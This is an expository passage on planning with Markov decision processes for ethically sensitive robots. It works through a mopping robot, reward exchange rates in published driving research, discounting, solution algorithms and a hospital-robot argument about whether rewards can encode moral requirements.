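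$$\frac{1000}{10} = 100 \text{ clean floors per death} \qquad \frac{1000}{2} = 500 \text{ questions per death}$$

The robot counts one death as bad as losing 100 clean floors or asking 500 questions. These rates are easy to miss in the table, where -1000 seems like a severe penalty.

These rewards are far from realistic when compared with the value of a statistical life. If the 1,000-point penalty for death represents $11.6 million, then a clean floor is worth $116,000 and the annoyance of one question costs $23,200. To value a clean floor at a more reasonable $20 while keeping its reward at +10, we would have to change the penalty for death to -5.8 million. The example uses -1000 so that the effects of the trade-off are easy to see.

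The rate between injury and death needs checking as well. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a designer who assigns -10 to an injury and -100 to a death. Ten injuries then equal one death, which they say does not match intuition. The mopping robot's rate is even lower, at five recoverable falls to one death, so it would choose a plan that caused one death over a plan that caused six recoverable falls.

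Injuries are hard to score partly because they vary so much in severity. Ten bruises are clearly better than a death, but ten people paralysed for life may not be. The "recovered" state in the mopping model is similarly broad, covering both a woman who gets up with a sore elbow and one who spends three months in hospital. The designer could split it into several states and score them separately. That would not answer the objection that no number of bruises could ever equal a death, which applies to any set of weights.

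### How much crash risk published rewards accepted

Knox and colleagues developed a way to test exchange rates by comparing a risky choice with doing nothing. They applied it to research on training driverless cars by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, guided by a reward. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, all published between 2017 and 2020. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function and the other settings needed for the test, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

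In the test's three trips, the car either reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked. Knox and colleagues added up the rewards for each trip without discounting, and began by checking whether staying parked scored higher than crashing. They could check this for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the crash scored higher.

This happened because the rewards for driving added up while the penalty for crashing stayed small. In a paper about driving round a roundabout, half the trip earned more than 600 points for speed, and the crash lost only 10. The reward published with CARLA, a popular driving simulator, added 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. One metre of progress therefore offset the damage from 50,000 crashes, though a crash also ended the trip, so the car could earn no further reward.

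For the two papers that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Writing $G$ for the total reward of a trip and $p$ for the chance of arriving safely, they solved

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

This is the standard gamble again, with a trip in place of a treatment. In a paper about crossing a junction, staying parked scored -1, arriving scored 0.8 and crashing scored -10.1, which gives $p \approx 0.835$. The planner would therefore choose to cross even with about one crash for every five safe crossings. Each crossing was about 20 metres long, so this works out at one crash every 110 metres.

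Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed every 1.02 kilometres. That is 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old US drivers.

The researchers trained their programs in simulators, so these results don't mean that anyone put such cars on the road. One of the tasks was a racing game, to which ordinary safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also had to guess some speeds and distances, but the gap is so large that better guesses would hardly close it.

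Small penalties are useful early in training. A program that has only just started to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive. They also asked research groups how they had chosen their reward weights. All eight groups that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the program learned to drive acceptably. They had therefore chosen the weights to help the program learn, not to express a judgement about how much risk was worth taking.

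Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving rewards still used one fixed penalty for any collision, so a slow bump received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. They found no safety standard specifying what a driving reward should contain, and called for a framework for validating rewards.

The reward that Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, designed for a simulated car does distinguish between victims. It gives +25 for arriving, -10 for hitting another vehicle and -15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Applying the test to the rewards for arriving and for hitting a pedestrian, with 0 for staying parked, gives

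$$0 = 25p - 15(1-p), \qquad p = 0.375$$

With these rewards alone, the car would score higher by setting off than by staying parked, even if it hit a pedestrian or cyclist on 62% of its trips. The penalty for driving off the road is 15, the same as for hitting a pedestrian. However, Li and Okhrin train the car to limit a separate measure of risk to road users, so protecting pedestrians doesn't depend on the reward.

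That measure multiplies the chance of a collision by the estimated harm, which rises with each party's change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes about 95% of the total change in speed and the car about 5%. Li and Okhrin also penalise large differences in risk between road users and give extra weight to the worst harm. A simple sum of harms would treat a large risk to one cyclist the same as an equal total risk shared among ten.

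The test takes only a line of algebra for the mopping robot. Leaving the floor dirty scores 0, a clean floor scores 10 and a death scores -1000, so the robot is indifferent when

$$0 = 10p - 1000(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1000}{1010} \approx 0.990$$

If death were the only danger, the robot would choose to mop whenever the chance of killing someone was less than 1 in 101. If it mopped once a week, that would allow a death about every two years.

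### Setting the weights by asking people

A designer can choose the weights by asking people which risks they would accept, instead of guessing. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes one such procedure. The designer starts from a description of the task and lists the outcomes that matter, then picks reward terms that cover those outcomes without overlapping. People then say which of two results they prefer, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights.

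Here is how it could work for mopping. Ask the resident whether she would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death in return for a clean floor, which is the risk in the example if the robot mops without asking and calls for help at once. If she says no, the penalty for death, $D$, must satisfy

$$0.999 \times 10 - 0.001D < 0$$

so $D$ is more than 9,990. If she would accept a chance of one in a million, $D$ must be less than about 10 million. Her two answers rule out the example's penalty of 1,000, and further questions would narrow the range.

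The range depends on her answers, which may be unreliable. Most people have little feel for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, and she might answer differently after reading about an accident. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a way to measure how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the result may mislead designers if the person's stated preferences aren't their true ones. The resident can also accept risks only for herself, so if a neighbour often comes in through the kitchen, her willingness to take a risk doesn't make it acceptable to impose it on him.

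### Discounting harm

The discount factor changes the exchange rate between a benefit now and a harm later. Cloos's third household task, cleaning the kitchen counter, provides an example. If the robot sprays cleaning fluid while there is fruit on the counter, someone may eat the fruit and be poisoned. Suppose that spraying earns +10 at once and carries a 0.1 chance of a poisoning worth -400 fifty steps later. The value of spraying is

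$$10 - 0.1 \times 400 \times \gamma^{50} = 10 - 40\gamma^{50}$$

If leaving the counter alone scores 0, the robot sprays with a discount factor of 0.97, which gives spraying a value of +1.3, but not with 0.99, which gives it a value of -14.2. The decision switches at a discount factor of about 0.973, where $\gamma^{50} = 0.25$. A designer might pick 0.97 or 0.99 without much thought, but here the choice determines whether the robot takes a one in ten chance of poisoning someone.

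The discount factor also sets an exchange rate between present and future harm. At 0.97, a harm fifty steps away counts for about 22% of the same harm now, so the robot treats one poisoning now as equal to 4.6 poisonings fifty steps later. At 0.99, one poisoning now is equal to about 1.7 later ones.

How long fifty steps last depends on the model. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied used a discount factor of 0.99, although one author was not certain of the figure, and their steps ranged from a thirtieth of a second to two seconds. At that discount factor, a crash one minute away counts 0.2% as much as a crash now if steps last a tenth of a second, and 74% as much if they last two seconds. Another paper used 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a crash five seconds away counted about 0.5% as much as an immediate one. A designer who makes each step $k$ times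 longer has to replace $\gamma$ with $\gamma^k$ to keep the same discount per second.

One argument for discounting future harm is that it keeps the total value finite when a process has no end. A discount factor very close to 1 would do this too, so the argument doesn't support choosing 0.97. It also doesn't apply to a task that finishes, such as a single car journey. For such tasks, Knox and colleagues say the problem itself should generally not include discounting, even if some discounting helps the learning program find a solution.

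Another argument for discounting is that a later harm may never happen. If there is a 3% chance at each step that someone throws the fruit away, the chance that it is still there after fifty steps is $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%, and it makes sense to multiply the harm by that. But the designer can include the chance of the fruit being thrown away in the transition probabilities. The 0.1 in the example is already the overall chance of a poisoning, so discounting the harm for the same reason would count the uncertainty twice. A discount factor also applies to every future harm in the model, including those that nobody is likely to prevent.

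Discounting always makes a robot give less weight to future harm. The lower reliability of predictions further ahead would justify this only if they always overstated the harm, but the real chance of poisoning could just as well be higher than 0.1.

The argument for discounting because money can earn interest works better for a health service than for a household robot. If the service discounted money but not lives, it could make every programme look better by delaying it a year, so it would never start any. Many health economists therefore discount health benefits too, often at around 3% a year. Even if the same reasoning applied to the robot, 3% a year with one-minute steps would be a discount factor of 0.99999994 per step.

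People also have reason to want some harms to come later. Dying in ten years is better than dying today because the person gets ten more years of life. A reward that counted those years would capture the benefit without discounting. Delaying a poisoning from this afternoon to this evening brings no comparable benefit.

The main argument against discounting harm is still that delay doesn't make an injury any less serious. Discounting also rewards the robot for postponing harms it could prevent. With a discount factor of 0.97, delaying a poisoning by fifty steps is worth 78% as much as preventing it altogether. A robot might then choose an action that delays the danger over one that removes it but carries a larger penalty.

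Cloos's robot would get a negative reward as soon as it sprayed food, which is one way to keep discounting from shrinking the penalty. The designer would have to set the penalty's size by hand, and if the later poisoning also had a penalty, the robot would be penalized twice for the same harm.

A simpler method is to leave harm undiscounted wherever the task has an end, and to give the robot a different reason to hurry, such as a small penalty for each step the counter stays dirty. The robot then prefers to clean sooner, and a poisoning counts for -400 whenever it happens. The step penalty must be small because it adds up. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a case where a car stuck behind an obstacle earns a higher total reward by crashing into it, because the penalties for a long enough wait exceed the penalty for the crash.

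## Computing the best course of action

Now that the mopping example has probabilities and rewards, a planner can find the policy with the highest value. It could do this by listing every policy and comparing them, since three actions in "dirty floor" and two in "fallen" make only six policies. The office robot that fetches mail has 400 states and seven actions, which allow $7^{400}$ policies, a 339-digit number and far too many to compare. Planners avoid this problem by splitting the plan into small choices, one for each state.

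### The Bellman equation

Suppose we already knew how well the robot could do from every state that might come next. Choosing an action now would then be easy. For each action, we would add the reward for this step to the average value of the next states, then take the action with the largest total. The Bellman equation expresses this:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\right]$$

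Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy, and $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, including the reward for any outcome the action leads to. The value of a state is the highest total the robot can expect from any action, adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. Because the next state is uncertain, its value is averaged over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

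The equation lets a planner work out the later choices first. If the person is on the floor, the robot has the same two options with the same results, whether or not it asked before mopping. So the best action in "fallen" doesn't depend on what led to the fall, and the planner can find it before deciding whether the robot should ask.

When a task has a deadline, the best action can also depend on how much time is left. Boutilier and colleagues give an example in which an office robot always succeeds at delivering mail but succeeds at delivering coffee, which is worth more, only 30% of the time. The robot should fetch the mail if it has two steps left, but the coffee if it has three, because it will then have two chances to deliver it. If the task goes on forever and rewards are discounted, there is always a best policy that doesn't depend on the time.

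### Solving the mopping example

The mopping task ends after at most two decisions, so we can leave out discounting and work backward from the four end states. These states have a value of 0 because nothing happens after them, and we count the rewards for reaching them in the step before.

In "fallen", the two actions are worth:

$$\text{call at once: } 0.95 \times (-200) + 0.05 \times (-1000) = -240$$

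$$\text{finish first: } 10 + 0.80 \times (-200) + 0.20 \times (-1000) = -350$$

The robot should call at once, which makes "fallen" worth -240. We can now use that number for the first decision:

$$\text{mop now: } 0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times (-240) = 5.0$$

$$\text{ask, then mop: } -2 + 0.998 \times 10 + 0.002 \times (-240) = 7.5$$

Leaving the floor dirty has a value of 0. The best policy is therefore to ask before mopping and to call for help immediately if someone falls.

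A robot that looked only at immediate rewards would leave out the harm from a fall. It would score mopping now at 9.8, asking at 7.98 and leaving the floor at 0, so it would mop without asking. If the person fell, it would call for help at once, because the outcomes would then be only one step away. It would consider her safety only after she had fallen, and it would cause ten times as many falls as the robot that asks.

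### How the plan changes with the cost of a fall

The rewards are invented, so it is worth checking how much the plan depends on them. Let $L$ be the loss from a fall, which is 240 in the example. Mopping now is worth $9.8 - 0.02L$, asking is worth $7.98 - 0.002L$, and leaving the floor is worth 0. Comparing the three gives:

| Loss from a fall, $L$ | Best first action | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
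| Below about 101 | Mop now | 0.02 |
| About 101 to 3,990 | Ask, then mop | 0.002 |
| Above 3,990 | Leave the floor | 0 |

Multiplying the loss by ten, from 240 to 2,400, would not change what the robot does. But raising it from 3,980 to 4,000 would switch the robot from always asking and mopping to never mopping.

This happens because the value of each action, plotted against $L$, is a straight line whose slope is set by the chance of a fall. The planner always picks the action with the highest line, so changing $L$ doesn't change the robot's behaviour until another line crosses above it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same structure for any problem with weighted objectives. The values of the policies that are best for some weight form an upper surface, and the best policy changes only where two parts of that surface meet.

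The designer doesn't set $L$ directly, since it comes from the penalties for injury and death. If the penalty for death is $D$ and the robot calls at once, then

$$L = 0.95 \times 200 + 0.05D = 190 + 0.05D$$

The penalty for death would have to rise from 1,000 to 76,000 before the robot stopped mopping. The resident's refusal to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for a clean floor implied a penalty above 9,990, which doesn't by itself rule out asking and mopping. The penalty of 5.8 million, based on the value of a statistical life and a clean floor worth $20, would rule out mopping. That result is less absurd than it sounds because even the careful policy carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which people would pay $1,160 to avoid at that valuation.

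The decision in "fallen" has a switching point too. If the penalty for death were below about 267, the robot would finish mopping before calling for help.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, describes the general pattern. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the value of taking any action and then following the best policy changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The best action, however, can change abruptly wherever two actions tie. In the mopping example, the chance of a fall differs by a factor of ten between the two sides of $L = 101$, but a designer who watched only the best available value would not notice, because it is about 7.8 on both sides.

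A small change in a probability can cause the same kind of jump. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent on a treadmill. If the agent is much faster than the treadmill, a small increase in the treadmill's speed makes no difference, but if the agent is only just faster, the same increase changes the best policy. In the mopping example, the chance of a fall when the robot mops without asking is 0.02. If it were below 0.01, the robot would stop asking.

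Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein treat these jumps in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* as a reason to keep ethics out of the reward entirely, because a small adjustment can have large and unpredictable effects. In a model this small, the effects are easy to predict, and a designer can publish the switching points along with the plan. A model with thousands of states may have too many switching points to list. The designer can still solve it with several penalties and see which decisions change, but could miss a jump between the penalties tested.

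Cloos wants the Utilibot to take the faster route to the phone, rather than a cautious "long route", when its user is having a stroke. He therefore gives a high reward for reaching the phone or the person, and a large penalty for every other state during the emergency, so that the faster route becomes the best one. The penalties need an upper limit, because if they are too large, the best route might involve knocking over anyone standing in the hallway.

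Another option is to smooth out the jump by making the robot choose partly at random. Xu proves that adding a reward for randomness, known as entropy regularization, makes the policy change gradually with the reward. However, the robot then sometimes takes a worse action. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is its value and $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. With $\alpha = 1$, the mopping robot would mop without asking about 8% of the time. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies from their ethics planner, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions, and it does seem hard to justify to someone who slipped after the robot randomly chose not to ask.

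### Value iteration

Working backward in a single pass is possible only if the robot can't return to an earlier state. In most homes it can, because floors get dirty again and people walk in and out of rooms. The values of the states then depend on one another.

*Value iteration* deals with this by starting from a guess and correcting it repeatedly. The planner gives every state a value, usually 0. It then goes through all the states, putting the current values into the right side of the Bellman equation to get new ones. It repeats these sweeps until the values almost stop changing, and finally picks the best action in each state. In the mopping example, the sweeps look like this:

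| Sweep | Value of "fallen" | Value of "dirty floor" | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | None yet |
| 1 | -240 | 9.8 | Mop now |
| 2 | -240 | 7.5 | Ask, then mop |
| 3 | -240 | 7.5 | Ask, then mop |

After one sweep, the plan is the same as the short-sighted robot's. The penalty for a fall doesn't affect the value of "dirty floor" until the second sweep. A harm fifty steps ahead would need about fifty sweeps to affect the first decision, so stopping early can miss the harms that planning was supposed to catch.

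Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, explain when the planner can stop updating its values. If the largest change in a sweep is below $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, the resulting policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value in every state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon = 1$, the planner must continue until no value changes by more than about 0.005 in a sweep.

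How much an error of one point matters depends on how many points a death subtracts. If a death subtracts 1,000 points, a policy that falls one point short of the optimum could be causing an extra death in every thousand runs. The designer should choose $\epsilon$ based on how much additional risk it could allow.

The number of sweeps depends heavily on the discount factor. After $n$ sweeps, the error in any value is at most $2M\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, where $M$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. If $M$ is 1,000, getting the error below one point takes at most 94 sweeps with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 1,215 with 0.99. Designers therefore have a computational reason to choose a low discount factor, unrelated to how much future injuries matter.

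Littman and colleagues also construct a case where value iteration keeps choosing the wrong action for a long time. The first action has no immediate penalty but leads to a penalty of 1 at every later step. The second has a single large penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the large penalty is 98.01 and the small ones add up to 99, so the second action is better. But value iteration chooses the first action until its running total of the small penalties exceeds 98.01, which takes about 459 sweeps. A home robot could face a similar choice between leaving a loose rug where someone might trip and taking an hour to fix it.

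### Policy iteration

Cloos chose a different algorithm for the Utilibot, *policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard published in 1960. It improves the policy directly, starting with any policy and alternating between two steps. The first step calculates the value of every state under the current policy. Because the policy fixes the action in each state, this step doesn't take a maximum over actions and only has to solve a set of linear equations, one per state. The second step uses those values to look for a better action in each state and switches to it if there is one. The algorithm stops when no switch would improve the policy.

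Suppose the mopping robot starts with a bad policy of mopping without asking and finishing the floor before calling for help. Under this policy, "fallen" is worth -350 and "dirty floor" is worth $9.8 - 0.02 \times 350 = 2.8$. Calling at once would raise the first value to -240, and asking would raise the second to $7.98 - 0.002 \times 350 = 7.28$, so the planner switches to both actions. The new policy has values of -240 and 7.5, and no other action improves on either, so the planner has found the best policy after one round of changes.

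Policy iteration finds an exactly optimal policy, apart from rounding errors. Each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state and better in at least one, so the algorithm never repeats a policy and must eventually stop. Boutilier and colleagues report that it usually needs far fewer rounds than value iteration, though each round takes more computation. They also describe a compromise, *modified policy iteration*, which estimates the current policy's values with a few quick sweeps instead of solving the equations exactly.

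In the worst case, however, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of states. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, showed this with models that involve no chance and have at most two actions per state. They arranged the rewards so that the successive policies count upward in binary, passing through every number before reaching the last.

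This shouldn't worry the designer of a home robot very much, because the construction needs a discount factor that gets extremely close to 1 as the model grows. Earlier proofs show that for any fixed discount factor, such as 0.99, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the algorithm performs well in practice despite its high worst-case complexity.

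The number of states is usually the bigger problem. With $N$ states and $M$ actions, a sweep of value iteration takes up to about $MN^2$ calculations, and solving the equations in policy iteration takes about $N^3$. Adding records of a promise, a refusal, a warning and a pill schedule increased the office robot's states from 400 to 28,800, a factor of 72. A sweep then takes about 5,000 times as many calculations, and solving the equations takes about 370,000 times as many. The real increase can be smaller, because most actions lead to only a few possible next states and a program can skip the rest.

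### The linear program and occupancy measures

The third method turns the whole problem into a linear program, in which a solver maximises a weighted sum subject to conditions that are themselves weighted sums. Its variables are *occupancy measures*. The occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected (discounted) number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program is:

$$\max_{\mu} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

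$$\text{subject to } \sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a) \text{ for every } s', \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0$$

Here $d(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$. The first line adds up the reward from each action, multiplied by how often the robot takes it. The condition below it keeps the counts consistent. Littman and colleagues compare this condition to a flow, because whatever enters a state, at the start or from other states, must leave through some action.

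For the mopping robot, let $m$, $a$ and $l$ be the expected numbers of times it mops now, asks first and leaves the floor. Let $c$ and $f$ be the expected numbers of times it calls at once and finishes first after a fall. Without discounting, and ignoring the end states, the program becomes:

$$\max\; 9.8m + 7.98a + 0l - 240c - 350f$$

$$m + a + l = 1, \qquad c + f = 0.02m + 0.002a$$

with no variable below 0. The solution is $a = 1$ and $c = 0.002$, with the others at 0. The total is $7.98 - 0.48 = 7.5$, as before.

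To turn the solution back into a policy, we divide each occupancy measure by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')}$$

In "fallen", this ratio is $0.002/0.002 = 1$, so the robot always calls at once. If a state's total is 0, the robot never reaches it under this policy, and the formula gives no action for it. Someone still has to specify what the robot should do there in case the model is wrong.

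The main advantage of occupancy measures for safety is that they show how often to expect an accident. Here, $c = 0.002$ means two expected falls in every thousand moppings, which we can't learn from the value 7.5. The expected number of deaths per mopping is $0.05c + 0.20f$, or one in every ten thousand moppings. A designer can read these numbers from the solution or limit them by adding a condition to the program. Svegliato and colleagues add such a condition to make a policy comply with a moral principle.

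Some algorithms solve linear programs exactly in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the data, whatever the discount factor. Littman and colleagues warn that these algorithms were very slow in practice, so people mostly used the simplex method, which isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time. When the solution is approximate, a small error in the program can cause an arbitrarily large error in the policy, according to *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017). A designer can guard against this by calculating the finished policy's value separately, as in the first step of policy iteration.

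### Planning with fewer states

All three methods consider every state in the model, including many that the robot will never encounter. If the starting state is known, *heuristic search* can ignore most of these states. The planner builds a tree from the present state, with branches for each action and each possible result, and expands only the branches that could still belong to the best plan.

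The planner decides which branches to drop by quickly estimating the most each one could be worth. For example, asking first can be worth at most 8 points, because a clean floor earns 10 and asking loses 2. If the penalty for a fall were only 40 points, mopping now would be worth 9, and the planner could reject asking without examining what happens afterwards. Rejecting branches this way is safe only if the estimates are never too low. If an estimate undervalued asking, the planner could reject the safest action before examining it.

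Kolker and colleagues base their ethics planner on a search algorithm of this kind, AO*. Another method, real-time dynamic programming, alternates between planning and acting. After each action, the robot sees what happened, drops the branches for the other outcomes, and searches further ahead from there. It can act before searching to the end of the task, but then it has to rely on estimates for anything beyond the edge of the tree.

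Some planners save more time by sampling possible results of each action instead of considering all of them. This is risky when the important results are rare. If a planner draws 100 samples of what happens after the robot asks and mops, there is an 82% chance that none includes a fall, in which case the planner would treat the action as perfectly safe.

*Factored models* also save work. They describe each state by its features, such as the robot's location and whether the floor is wet, and specify how each action affects each feature. This can make the model exponentially smaller than a list of states. The planner can also group states whose differences don't matter. Boutilier and colleagues give an example in which the office robot has four yes-or-no features, and therefore 16 states. A table with nine rows contains all their values, because it makes no difference whether the robot is holding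 mail once there is no mail left to deliver.

Neither approach helps in every case. If everything in the house can affect the person's safety, most states are reachable and most differences between them matter. MDPs are guaranteed to be solvable in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can double with each new feature, so a factored model may be short to write down and still be very hard to solve.

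### What the decomposition assumes

Splitting a plan into one choice per state works only under three assumptions. Two are that utility is additive and that a policy's value is its expected utility. Kolker and colleagues combine these when they say that Bellman's result requires a policy's value to be its expected additive utility. The third is the Markov property. Many moral objections to planning with rewards are objections to one of these assumptions.

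The first assumption is that rewards add up. The best action in "fallen" doesn't depend on what happened earlier, because earlier rewards are already fixed and add the same number to both options. If a second fall in the same week counted as three times as bad as the first, the right decision about mopping would depend on whether the person had already fallen that week. The state would then have to record this, like the time since the last pill.

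The Markov property is needed for a similar reason. If the chance of dying from a fall depended on an earlier fall that the state didn't record, no single value for "fallen" could be right.

The third assumption is that the planner should maximise the average result. The best mopping policy averages 7.5, scoring 8 in 998 runs out of 1,000 and either -202 or -1,002 in each of the other two. The average is convenient because each state contributes its value multiplied by the chance of reaching it. That chance doesn't depend on the action chosen in the state, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

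Other standards don't have this property. Suppose the only requirement were that the overall chance of death stay below 1 in 1,000. If the robot asks before mopping, it could finish the floor before calling for help and still meet the limit, because the chance of death would be $0.002 \times 0.20 = 0.0004$. If it mops without asking, finishing first would raise the chance to 0.004, which is over the limit. Whether the robot may leave someone lying on the floor would then depend on how unlikely her fall had been, so a planner could not choose the robot's action from the state "fallen" alone.

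## Whether reward weights can express a moral requirement

The mopping robot calls for help at once when someone falls, but it would finish the floor first if the penalty for death were low enough. Many people would say that whether the robot helps shouldn't depend on the size of a penalty. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) argue in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* that no choice of rewards can guarantee acceptable behaviour, using a hospital robot as their example.

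### The hospital robot

The robot looks after up to three patients, each in a separate room. It uses energy whenever it travels along a hallway, and once it starts recharging it can't stop until its battery is full. Patients call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The calls don't include their urgency, because patients might claim an emergency to get faster service, so the robot has to rely on probabilities. At each decision, it can answer a call or recharge.

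Baum and colleagues model this as an MDP with rewards for completed tasks and a penalty for running out of power. If saving a life earns more than a flat battery costs, the robot will put a patient's life ahead of its own operation. Now suppose it is with a patient whose heart has stopped. It has enough power to resuscitate him but not to get back to the charging station afterwards, and other emergencies are likely later. The argument then goes as follows:

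1. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and the designer can influence the choice by changing the utilities.
2. Whatever utilities the designer picks, there could be a situation in which recharging has a higher expected utility than resuscitating the patient.
3. In that situation, the robot ought to resuscitate him.
4. Therefore, whatever the utilities, the planner could choose something the robot ought not to do.

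Baum and colleagues conclude that the robot also needs explicit constraints on what it may do.

They don't give any numbers, so here are some invented ones. If the robot acts now, the patient has a 0.5 chance of surviving. If it recharges, he dies, but there is a 0.9 chance of two later emergencies, and the robot can save each of those patients half the time. Nobody else can help, and a robot with a flat battery saves no one. Recharging therefore saves

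$$0.9 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

lives in expectation, compared with 0.5 for staying. If each life saved earns a reward of $c$, the robot compares $0.9c$ with $0.5c$ and leaves, however large $c$ is. It would leave even if the later emergencies had only a 51% chance of happening.

The claim about "whatever utilities" is a little too strong. A reward that counted only the patient in the room would keep the robot there, but it would never give the robot a reason to save power for anyone else. A low discount factor would also keep the robot there. If the later emergencies are ten steps away, any discount factor below about 0.943 makes staying the better choice, but later deaths would then count for less in all the robot's other decisions. The claim does hold for any reward that gives every life saved the same positive value, whenever the robot saves it.

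The controversial claim is that the robot ought to stay. Baum and colleagues say only that "at least some ethicists" would accept it. One could defend it by saying that the patient needs help now and the robot can give it, so he has a claim on the robot that people who may never fall ill do not yet have.

### Adding a penalty for leaving a patient

One reply is that if abandoning a patient is wrong, the designer can add a penalty for it to the reward. Suppose a life is worth 1,000 points, so staying is worth 500 and recharging is worth 900. A penalty of 500 for leaving lowers the value of recharging to 400, and the robot stays.

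If there are three later emergencies instead of two, however, recharging is worth $0.9 \times 3 \times 0.5 \times 1000 = 1350$ before the penalty. That is 850 more than staying, so the robot leaves again despite a penalty of 500. With ten, the penalty would have to exceed 4,000.

A defender of rewards can make the penalty bigger. A small hospital can have only a limited number of emergencies during one battery charge, so a penalty of 10,000 might cover every case the robot will ever face. This is a good reply for one hospital with a reliable model, but someone would have to check the penalty again if the hospital moved the robot to a busier ward.

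The designer also has to decide what the penalty is for. Suppose it applies to every patient who needs resuscitation and gets no help. The robot fails one patient if it leaves, but if it stays, its battery goes flat and it fails an expected $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ patients later. The penalty therefore increases the advantage of leaving from 400 to 800. To keep the robot in the room, the penalty must apply to walking away from a patient but not to being unable to reach one. The designer has to add this moral distinction to the model, because it doesn't follow from counting lives saved.

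Even then, the planner counts walking away as a penalty to keep low in total, so it would walk away from one patient to avoid walking away from several others later. People who think abandoning a patient is forbidden usually think it is still forbidden when it would prevent more abandonments.

An infinite penalty would prevent these trade-offs, but it can leave the planner unable to choose between options. If two patients' hearts stop at the same time, the robot has to leave one of them, so both options are worth minus infinity. The same is true of every plan if each one carries even a tiny chance of this happening.

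A finite penalty does have one advantage. Because the planner accounts for future penalties, it favors recharging early, before the robot has to choose between a patient and the charging station. This might save more people than any rule about what to do once the robot faces that choice.

### Trust and the consequentialist's answer

Baum and colleagues also argue that even an ethicist who thinks recharging is right would probably not want anyone to build a robot that does it, because people who saw the robot turn around and leave a dying patient would stop trusting it.

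The argument about trust doesn't show that leaving is wrong, because people can distrust a robot for doing the right thing. It also depends on someone finding out that the robot left. If the patient were alone and unconscious and nobody ever checked the robot's records, the argument would give the robot no reason to stay.

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their outcomes, can answer both arguments. She can reply to the moral argument by saying that the robot ought to recharge, because the patients who collapse later matter just as much and staying loses 0.4 lives in expectation. We may sympathise more with the patient in the room simply because we can picture him. Medical teams in a disaster sometimes pass over people who are unlikely to survive to treat others, and most of us accept this, though those others are already there and known to need help.

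She can reply to the argument about trust that a loss of trust is itself a consequence. If leaving one patient made others reluctant to call the robot, and this led to another 0.5 expected deaths, recharging would save only 0.4 lives overall. The planner would then choose to stay, even without a penalty for leaving. On this view, the designer's mistake was to leave people's reactions out of the model.

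Baum and colleagues concede that adjusting the utilities might be all that machine ethics requires if consequentialism is true and the robot is a full moral agent, because such an agent would take the effects on trust into account. But they object that robots are not full moral agents and that consequentialism is not the common-sense view of morality.

The point about robots is the stronger of the two, since a hospital robot is unlikely to have a model of public opinion. But the designer can consider public opinion in advance, and might find that robots save more lives overall if they never leave a patient. A consequentialist would then want the same rule as Baum and colleagues, but as a decision procedure rather than a criterion of rightness. The two sides would still disagree about a hospital where the rule led to more deaths even after accounting for trust.

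### Fairness between people

Two plans can also cause the same total harm but divide it differently. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) tests three ways for a simulated car to divide harm. The car's state is its position, direction, speed and steering angle, and its 15 actions combine three accelerations with five rates of steering. In ordinary driving, an MDP rewards the car for following its route and penalises it for breaking traffic rules or getting too close to other road users.

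If every available action leads to a collision, the car stops using this reward and compares the expected harm to each road user instead. The harm is the change in that road user's speed multiplied by a factor for physical vulnerability. De Moura and colleagues then apply one of three rules:

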